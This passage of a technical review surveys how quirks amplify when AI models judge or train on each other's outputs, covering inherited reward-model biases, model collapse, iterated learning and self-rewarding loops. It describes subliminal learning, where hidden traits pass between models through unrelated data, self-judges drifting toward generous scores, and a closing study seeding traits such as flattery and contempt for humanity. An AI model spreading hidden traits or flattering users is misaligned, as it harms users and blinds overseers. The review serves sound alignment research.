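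In the examples Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's explanations praised depth, citations and the amount of information. The small judge learned to reward vivid, knowledgeable answers even when they didn't address the question. If that is typical, the judge has learned to prefer more detail, not just GPT-4's usual style. This preference has no upper limit, so it would be more likely to start a runaway than a preference for predictable text. But it would still have to get stronger as the teacher's own answers became more detailed, and Liu and colleagues did not vary how detailed those answers were.

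### Tastes that come with the weights

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may keep that model's preferences even if all its preference data come from people. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

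Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The top-ranked answers were forms of "Freedom" for the Llama version and forms of "Love" for the Gemma version.

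The base language models already had these leanings. Even before instruction training, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to the achievement words as answers, and Gemma to the relationship words. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families using the log-ratio of their probabilities, which is essentially DPO's score with one model as the policy and the other as the reference. They weighted it to ignore words that neither model was likely to produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally widened with model size.

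To rule out differences in training, the team built its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps, then leveled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap became small after roughly 100,000 comparisons. But Qwen-based reward models still differed from the other two after 100,000, and a pair built by another team showed a clear gap after more than 630,000. That team had designed its reward models to keep their ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues think this may have preserved the base models' preferences. If so, a judge like DeepSeek-V4, which uses one network for both writing and judging, might also keep its base model's preferences.

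This is the best evidence so far that $\eta$, the change in the next judge's weight on a quirk when the policy's average rises by one unit, can be positive. Models that were more likely to say certain words became judges that rewarded those words more. The experiments also suggest that $\eta$ depends on how much fresh preference data each judge is trained on, since more data usually brought the judges closer together. A developer who retrains the judge on a large set of human comparisons every generation may end up with a small $\eta$. A developer who only prompts the latest policy to act as judge adds no new data that could weaken the preferences the judge inherits.

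### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering a quirk out of the training data might not stop the next model from inheriting it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text that has no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the experimenters discard any output containing anything else. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, without the cat instructions. When asked for its favorite animal, the student in some cases names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

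One explanation is that most of the transfer happens through a few tokens (the units of text that models predict). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that later researchers found the transfer depended on rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly removed the effect.

Cloud and colleagues found the transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) supports this for letter counting, a skill that a Qwen teacher passed on through its answers to ordinary instructions. In one setup, a student with the same base reached 59.8% accuracy, up from about 27%, while a student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found significant transfer between small models that had started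 from different random weights and seen their training data in different orders. It also found transfer between models of different sizes and between models trained on different collections of text. A close relationship between teacher and student probably helps, but they need not share starting weights.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. They found it with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and it was strongest when that set was moderate in size. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as during training, but in only 12.9% when given none. A developer who trains all the weights on varied prompts would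 probably see a much weaker effect.

In the experiments so far, one text-generating model passes a trait to another. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the teacher with a judge. Their students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a favorite animal, and it rewarded each list according to the probability it assigned to that list. Every run had a matching run whose judge favored a different animal.

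Kim and Choi found that after 80 training steps, the student's preference had moved toward its own judge's animal, relative to the twin, in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animal the student named changed in only two of the twelve combinations where the researchers sampled answers. Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in any combination where the judge was built on another family's model or was a larger model from the student's own family.

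In Kim and Choi's account, one training step changes the student's preference by approximately the covariance, across the student's lists, between the judge's score for a list and how strongly that list's probability is tied to the preference in the student's weights. A judge with a strong preference can therefore pass on none of it if the lists it favors are not the ones tied to that preference in the student. This happened with judges built on other models. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the twin judges, which was a few percent of the reward's variance, and the transfer disappeared.

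This route carries a preference from judge to policy without any visible trait in between. If the policy became the next judge, it might keep the preference, although Kim and Choi did not test their students as judges. The preference would more likely fade than grow, because so little of it reached the students.

### What it would take to measure $\eta$

None of these studies measures $\eta$. Self-preference scores describe one judge at one time, and leakage scores compare students under judges that stay the same. Liu and colleagues built judges from different teachers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but those teachers differ in far more than one quirk. Christian and colleagues came closest by looking at the same words in the language models and the reward models. But Llama and Gemma also differ in many ways, and a difference in word ranks doesn't measure extra reward per unit of a quirk.

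To measure $\eta$ for length, an experimenter could train several versions of one policy to write answers of different average lengths, then turn each version into a judge by the method the developer uses, such as prompting it to compare answers or building a reward model from its weights. Each judge would compare the same matched pairs of answers. A judge's weight on length is its log-odds of choosing the longer answer divided by the difference in length, and $\eta$ is the slope of that weight against the policies' average length.

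Suppose the judge built from the original policy has a 55% chance of picking the longer of two answers that differ in length by one standard deviation, and the judge built from a policy whose answers are one standard deviation longer on average has a 60% chance. The weight on length has risen from 0.20 to 0.41, so $\eta$ is about 0.2. With a fixed anchor, the loop gain would be only 0.1 at $\beta=2$, but it would be 2 at $\beta=0.1$, which is enough for a runaway. The study would therefore also have to report $\beta$ and the variance of length among the policy's answers for readers to work out the loop gain from $\eta$.

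A difference of five percentage points is also hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 pairs per judge, the standard error of $\eta$ in this example would be about 0.09, not counting variation between training runs. That variation could be large, since when Kim and Choi fine-tuned judges that differed only in random seed, the effect on the student sometimes changed direction. A credible estimate would need several judges at each length.

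The pairs should also cover a range of lengths. If the judge built from the wordier policy prefers 400 words to 300 but also prefers 400 to 500, its preferred length has shifted and the simple slope would be misleading. If it prefers the longer answer at every length, and by more than its predecessor did, its preference is the kind Lande's equations require.

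## Training on earlier models' outputs: model collapse and iterated learning

A quirk can also pass between generations without a judge if a new model learns from text that an older one wrote. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied what a chain of such models loses, and cognitive scientists have studied what it eventually produces. Their results for copying without selection provide a baseline for measuring the effect of selection.

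### What sampling loses

Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those answers. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, a successor that copied its training data perfectly would never use the phrase, and neither would any later model trained only on outputs from this line. If each generation trains on 1,000 answers from the previous one, the chance that the phrase has vanished rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. With a million answers per generation, the phrase would almost certainly survive all ten, so the risk of losing a feature depends on how rare it is relative to the size of the training set.

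This process is genetic drift, with answers in place of animals. A common quirk drifts too, but its share is as likely to rise as to fall. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if each model perfectly copies the distribution of its training data, the chain always ends with a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A quirk found in 20% of answers therefore has a 20% chance of ending up in all of them. By the standard approximation from population genetics, though, the quirk would take about 1,000 generations of 1,000 answers each to either take over or disappear.

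Shumailov and colleagues gave the name "model collapse" to this process and to the errors that make it worse in practice, such as a network's inability to represent its training data exactly. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They also proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero while the average drifts away from its starting point.

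The wandering is slow. With 1,000 answers per generation, the average length would typically move 0.1 standard deviations in either direction over ten generations. In the four-case model of a training loop, a frozen judge with a replaced anchor moved the average ten times as far in the same number of rounds, always toward longer answers.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write continuations for the whole training set, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real articles less well. They produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

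Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and this probably contributed to the narrowing. Many developers sample at a temperature below 1, which has a similar effect. A temperature of 0.8 raises every probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model would start 60% of its answers with a bullet point at temperature 1, and the choice depends on a single token, it will start 62% of them that way at 0.8. If each new model copied the previous one's outputs perfectly and was sampled at the same temperature, the share would reach 78% after five generations and 98% after ten. A habit that started at 40% would nearly disappear. Fu and colleagues' self-reward produces the same sharpening, but low-temperature sampling does so without any reward.

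### Replacing human data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues' results alarmed many people because the web was filling up with model-written text. But in the harshest versions of these experiments, each generation discards all the data that earlier generations learned from. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the old data and adding the new in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, which were originally written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When each generation's stories replaced the last, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original ones, but when the stories accumulated, later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

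An accumulating data set also gets larger, which could explain the result by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tried replacing the old data with purely synthetic stories, in a set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

Their analysis of simple linear models suggests why. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the additions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 1.64. If each generation's data is instead replaced with a larger synthetic set, the additions shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. Accumulation worked less well in a test with pictures of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images.

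Part of the dispute since then has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had become worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it avoiding collapse because the error had stopped growing. Even Shumailov and colleagues' language result can be read both ways, since in its 2023 version the models' error measure leveled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

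Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his co-authors conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic scenarios, but that losing rare content is a real threat. More recent work mostly fits that view. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable under pure replacement and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that mixed data are safe for language models as long as the synthetic share stays below a task-dependent limit.

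Synthetic data can still harm a model without causing catastrophic collapse. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. This is a stricter test than checking whether error stays bounded.

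All these measures concern overall error or variety, so a model could pass every one of them even if a quirk had grown, for example, if it used a pet phrase in three times as many answers as its ancestor did.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

Unlike sampling loss, a learner's biases push its output in a particular direction. When evidence is ambiguous, a learner fills the gaps with what it already expects, and its output passes those expectations to the next learner. Cognitive scientists call such a chain iterated learning and first used it to model how languages evolve.

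In 2007, Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the main result about iterated learning, which is that the hypotheses in a chain of Bayesian learners come to follow the learners' shared prior from any starting point, so the original data eventually stop mattering. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) explains how this works. Each learner starts with the same prior, a set of probabilities $p(h)$ for the hypotheses $h$ it might adopt. It sees data $d$ from the previous learner, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws a hypothesis from the result, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. If the first hypothesis comes from the prior, then $h$ and $d$ together follow the joint distribution $p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, and a new hypothesis drawn from $p(h \mid d)$ follows the prior again, so the chain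 stays at the prior once it reaches it.

For example, let the hypothesis be the rate at which answers contain some quirk, and let every learner start with a Beta(2, 8) prior. This prior has an average of 20% and carries as much weight as 10 observed answers, 2 of them with the quirk. A learner that sees 90 answers, $k$ of them with the quirk, will estimate a rate of $(2 + k)/100$. If the previous learner's rate was $p$, then $k$ is $90p$ on average, so the expected new rate is

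$$0.02 + 0.9\,p = p + 0.1\,(0.2 - p)$$

Each generation moves the expected rate a tenth of the way toward 20%.

| Generation | Starting at 80% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 55% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 41% | 13% |
| 20 | 27% | 18% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |

The right-hand column shows amplification: the quirk ends up 20 times as common as in the original data, although no judge favored it. But each step is smaller than the last, whereas in a runaway the steps get larger. Each full turn of the loop multiplies the distance from 20% by 0.9, so the loop gain is 0.9. With $n$ observations the gain is $n/(n+10)$, which is below 1 for any $n$. More data therefore slows the approach to 20% but can't cause a runaway.

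The table shows averages. Any single chain keeps fluctuating, in this example around 20% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so one product line could stay well above the limit for a while by chance.

Two changes to the setup weaken the pull toward the prior. One is to let the training sets grow. Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a slight, steady increase is enough to keep a chain from losing the information it started with. If each learner in the example saw 10% more answers than the last, the chain that started at 80% would settle near 38% instead of 20%.

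The other change is to let each learner start from its predecessor's updated beliefs, as a developer does by continuing to train the latest model. The expected rate then stays where the first learner left it, because each learner's data match what it already believes. Like replacing the anchor in preference training, this removes the force that would resist a push from a judge, but doesn't itself push the quirk in any direction.

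A language model's prior may favor extreme values, unlike the gently humped prior in this example. Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the results of 10 coin flips, asked it to estimate the chance of heads, generated 10 new flips at that rate, and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70%, but most estimates ended up near 0% or 100%. People show a similar pattern in such experiments. If models treated their own habits the way GPT-4 treated coins, a habit would tend to appear in nearly every answer or almost none. But estimating a coin's bias is a different task from writing in a certain style, and GPT-4's weights never changed during the experiment.

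### Language models as learners with a bias

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this theory to models that learn from one another. Its learners adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. If the prior favors one habit over another by 60 to 40, learners that draw at random will show the first habit 60% of the time in the long run. Learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis will eventually settle on one habit, normally the one the prior favors. Ren and colleagues write that a chain amplifies bias in the sense that a slight leaning becomes a near-certainty. The prior itself never changes, and the process ends once the chain has settled.

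Ren and colleagues tested the idea with a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku or Mixtral inferred a rule from a few examples, then wrote new examples for the next copy of the same model. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. They tried six strengths of this hint. The examples didn't show whether the screen switched on the light. Yet when they gave only weak evidence about the light, under five of the six hints later copies became almost certain to infer that the screen did not switch it on.

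In another test, models invented acronyms and favored ones that spell common words. When 4 to 10 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, such words made up 92% to 98% of the acronyms at the end. When only 2 were, the final share was 44%, so the starting examples still had some influence. Passing on only the uncommon acronyms kept the share between 22% and 50%. Such a filter is the third element of Ren and colleagues' theory, which predicts that the chain settles on the hypothesis the prior favors among those the filter allows.

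Ren and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 model with online DPO, using another language model as the judge to rank its answers. Answers grew much longer than under ordinary preference training from human feedback. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stronger instruction hurt helpfulness a lot. This is good evidence that a developer can restrain a known quirk, but weaker evidence for the theory, because the judge's preference for long answers could have produced the growth regardless of the policy's prior.

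### Ten generations and three filters

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a longer chain and changed the models' weights. They started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and two models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the training data for a fresh copy of the original model. Only the text passed down the chain, so every learner had the same prior, as the theory requires. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

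Guo and colleagues mainly measured compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For example, a compositional text would use the same word order for a girl lending her brother a bike as for a bank lending a customer money. They compared a chain that kept all the text with one that kept a random 70% and one that kept the 70% that scored best on three tasks. A larger Llama model did the scoring by checking whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

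| Filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Best 70% on tasks | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose for three generations and then fell below its starting level. Guo and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they started with artificial text that was already perfectly regular (0.52, then 0.54, then 0.33), which suggests that the rise does not only reflect the removal of messy sentences from the original text.

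They explain the pattern with an idea from experiments on human learners. Passing a language from learner to learner favors whatever is easy to learn. This makes the language more systematic at first, but if ease of learning is the only pressure, the language eventually loses useful distinctions, because using one word for everything is easier still. The need to be understood preserves those distinctions. The task-based filter has a similar effect because it removes passages that a reader couldn't use, whereas a random filter removes clear and muddled passages equally often.

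The filter was much less effective against a habit that doesn't hinder readers. Without it, irregular verb forms declined by 42.7% over ten generations, as models came to write "wringed" for "wrung". With it, they still declined by 15.3%, presumably because readers understand "wringed". The same would apply to many quirks of style. In the unfiltered chain, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, at a fairly steady two to three percentage points per generation. Iterated learning predicts that this growth will level off, but ten generations were too few to show it.

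Other systems may behave differently. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple networks that settle on a structured data set without degradation. Developers can also combine several protections. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each new model starts from the same base and trains on all the verified data collected so far.

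### Retraining on selected answers

A selector with a quirk would keep text that had the quirk, just as the task-based filter kept useful text. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the effects of this kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example was image generators such as Midjourney, which show users four pictures and let them pick one. If the chosen pictures end up in the next model's training data, users are selecting what it learns.

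In their model, the generator produces $K$ candidates and the selector picks one, with a probability proportional to $u = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's reward. The next model learns the distribution of the winners:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u(x)}{u(x) + u(x_2) + \dots + u(x_K)}\right]$$

The average is over the other candidates, $x_2$ to $x_K$, which also come from the current model. As $K$ grows, the rule approaches

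$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

This is the solution for one round of preference training with $\beta = 1$, even though the developer only copied the winners and never computed a reward. The rewards add up over rounds, as they do whenever the anchor is replaced, so ten rounds match a single round at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the earlier bullet-point example. The effect is weaker with few candidates. For small bonuses, it is about half as strong with two candidates and three-quarters as strong with four.

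Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Eventually the variance vanishes and the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. When they rewarded an image generator for pictures that a classifier recognized as airplanes, it produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another run, they rewarded pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. Some kinds of object still displaced others, because the classifier was more confident about pictures of them.

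The theorem assumes that the reward has a maximum. If a selector always favors the longer answer, the reward has no maximum, and the average length can keep growing, as it does with a frozen judge and a replaced anchor.

Mixing in real data changes the outcome. If a share $s$ of the training data consists of selected outputs and the rest is real, the next model is

$$p_{t+1} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{real}} + s\,p_{\text{selected}}$$

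Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model then stays within a fixed distance of the real data if $s$ is below $1/K$. In their experiment with the confident classifier, training on one-third selected pictures and two-thirds real ones kept the kinds of object roughly balanced, while the average reward rose a little and leveled off.

To see how much real data a quirk would require, suppose people use bullets in 20% of answers and a selector multiplies the odds by 2.7 every round. With many candidates, the rule leads to these long-run shares:

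| Human-written share of training data | Answers with bullets in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 22% |

A little human data keeps a judge's quirk from taking over completely, but the model still develops a very strong habit. Keeping 10% human data nearly protected Shumailov and colleagues' models from collapse, but it would do little against a biased selector. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) similarly found that limited real data did not protect image generators when some selectors were malicious.

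### When the selector's taste changes too

Ferbach and colleagues kept the selector's taste fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it move toward whatever the model produces, on the grounds that people get used to what they see. They describe the taste as a list of weights $w$ on features of the output, and after each round it becomes

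$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

where $\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$ is the new model's average output and $a$ is how quickly people adapt. This gives the theory the link that Lande's equations require, a preference that changes because the trait has changed. Wei and colleagues proved that without real data, any type of output can lock in if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the selector's taste. With enough real data, there is only one outcome, whatever the start.

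The proof requires almost all the training data to be real. At the sharpness of choice used in the experiments, it covers only training sets in which selected outputs make up less than about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants reflect the worst case, and much less real data was enough in their experiments. With 90% real pictures, an image generator kept a nearly even mix of ten kinds of object for 20 rounds, whether the selector started out preferring airplanes or cats. With no real pictures, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the selector preferred them, and the share of cats rose similarly when it preferred cats.

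The taste for airplanes or cats could not grow in the runs that produced those takeovers, because it started at the maximum strength the model allows. People also adapted by only 1% per round, so about 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. A selector with fixed tastes would have produced nearly the same result. The equations allow a weak preference to strengthen, up to the maximum, as the preferred item becomes more common, but a test of this would have to start with a weak preference.

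## Experiments that run the whole loop for several generations

Wei and colleagues wrote the rule that determined how their selector's preferences changed. In self-rewarding training, preferences can change without such a rule, because one model both answers and judges, and any training that changes its answers can also change its preferences.

### One model that answers and judges

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran this loop on Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer to produce M1. M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, and DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 wrote and graded its own answers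 in the same way, and DPO on 6,942 of its pairs turned it into M3.

Each round started from the previous round's model, so this loop had a replaced anchor and an inherited judge. The equations predict that, under this combination, a quirk will increase by a larger amount each round if the judge favors it and favors it more strongly as the policy uses it more.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
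|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

GPT-4 picked the winners, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have helped. Team members also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The models improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning.

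Answers grew by 460 characters in the first round of self-reward and by 1,000 in the second, but the second round also used 75% more pairs. Per 1,000 pairs, growth still accelerated in characters, from 116 to 144, but slowed in percentage terms, from about 9.3% to 7.4%. Two rounds are too few to show which scale is the right one.

They also can't show whether the judge's preference for length changed. The judge agreed with people slightly more often each round, but agreement doesn't measure how much extra credit it gave for length. A second run with M1 frozen as the judge for both rounds would have helped. If answers had grown just as much in that run, the inherited judge would not have mattered.

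### Controlling length and training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from a team at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, made two changes to the loop. One was to favor shorter answers when scores were close. The team chose the shortest of the answers with scores near the top and rejected the longest of those with scores near the bottom.

The other change gave the model a third role, which the team calls the meta-judge. Besides answering and judging, the model compared pairs of its own judgments and picked the more accurate one. In the first two rounds, these choices became training pairs for judging. The last two rounds trained the model only on answering.

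Four rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. In both versions, answers averaged 1,943 characters before the first round and about 2,000 after the fourth, so this simple rule almost stopped the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues had seen.

The team also varied the rule in the fourth round. The tier width in the table is the share of the range between the lowest and highest scores that counts as near the top or bottom.

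| Tier width | Length, ordinary self-rewarding | Length, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth round | 1,967 | 2,064 |
| 0 (no length rule) | 2,063 | 2,212 |
| 10% | 2,005 | not reported |
| 30% | 1,806 | 2,127 |
| 40% | not reported | 2,003 |

A width of 30% shortened the ordinary version's answers by 161 characters, but the meta-judge version's answers still grew by 63. Training the judge may have strengthened its preference for long answers. The team found a preference for long judgments in the meta-judge and filtered out the longest ones. But it didn't test whether the weight the judge gave to answer length had changed, and the two versions entered the fourth round with different models.

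The meta-judge's preference for generous judgments did clearly grow. When it compared two judgments with different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the next. The judge also became more generous, with its average score for the original Llama model's answers to a fixed set of prompts rising from 4.1 to more than 4.7 over the two rounds of judge training.

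This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Fisher's process. Generous scoring corresponds to the ornament, the meta-judge's preference for it corresponds to the mating preference, and both increased. But the increase in preference was measured over only one step, and the meta-judge was comparing different judgments the second time. Scores also could not go above 5, which limited how much more generous the scoring could become.

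Generosity alone wouldn't give the policy a quirk either, because raising every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change which answer wins. The harm came from scores bunching near the maximum, which left the judge unable to separate good answers from better ones. The team blames this and a growing bias toward whichever judgment came first for limiting further progress.

Later work suggests that measuring only overall length can miss part of the change. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model graded the individual steps of its mathematical reasoning. Its steps got longer over the rounds, but it needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

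### Why the signal can fade

In a self-rewarding loop, the chosen and rejected answers can also become more similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score both sets of answers from such a loop on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the two sets' scores shrank ninefold over four rounds, and the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers became more alike.

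Their explanation starts from the size of a DPO update. In the notation used earlier, where $s$ is the policy's own score for an answer, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\big]\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)-\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the weight on the pair, between 0 and 1, and the second is the direction of the update. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the representations of the two answers. If that distance goes to zero and the constant stays bounded, the two pulls cancel and training stops. This is another form of the loss of variance in the runaway model.

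Other loops have stalled early. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used DPO's own score as the reward, which is the open-ended judge described earlier. Length-adjusted win rates fell in the third round for both this loop and an ordinary self-judging loop. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts every round contributed.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by taking the chosen and rejected answers from different versions of the model. They used the initial model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scored below the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its best answer as the chosen one if it scored higher than the current model's best. This method reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same amount of compute.

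The remedy could also restore the training pressure behind a quirk. Suppose the initial model ends 20% of its answers with a reassuring line and the latest model ends 95% that way. Two random answers from the latest model differ in this respect only 9.5% of the time. If the chosen answer always comes from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, 77 of every 100 pairs differ on average, and in 76 of those the chosen answer has the line, even if the judge has no preference for it.

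### What the convergence proof covers

Fu and colleagues set out to explain why self-rewarding improves models instead of making them collapse. Their theorem uses the log-probability that the current policy assigns to an answer as the reward, so it doesn't cover a model that writes out a grade, as Yuan and colleagues' model did.

They describe a model's uncertainty with a condition number,

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

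where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. A model that gives its favorite answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has $\kappa = 2$. At 1%, $\kappa$ is 100. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail badly when $\kappa$ is large compared with the number of training examples, $n$. For $T$ rounds, they prove that the share of prompts on which the favorite answer still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most on the order of

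$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the condition number of the starting model. $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is the basis for the claim that repetition overcomes a poor start.

The proof assumes that the ideal policy for the training objective is one the model can represent. It also assumes that every prompt has a single favorite answer, ahead of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability, and that this favorite has a probability of at least $c$ in every round. Because the last assumption also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ can't start out larger than $A$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, the sum $A + B_T$ is at most 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never drops below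 10. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

The theorem also requires a very weak penalty, with $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ that is 0.01, and one exact round then raises every probability to the power 101 before rescaling. If a prompt had only two possible answers, one with 51% probability would jump to 98%. The guarantee therefore covers only the sharpening of an existing habit, which is different from exaggerating it.

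### Seven traits under repeated imitation

The broadest test of amplification so far is by Roe and colleagues. They gave each model one of seven traits and then trained each generation on the previous generation's outputs. Four of the traits were harmful: bad financial advice (their "misalignment" trait), contempt for humanity, hopelessness and flattery of the user. The other three were mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock.

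GPT-4o-mini rated every model's answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring trait strength and coherence from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplifying if its trait score, at the fourth cycle or later, was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the scoring.

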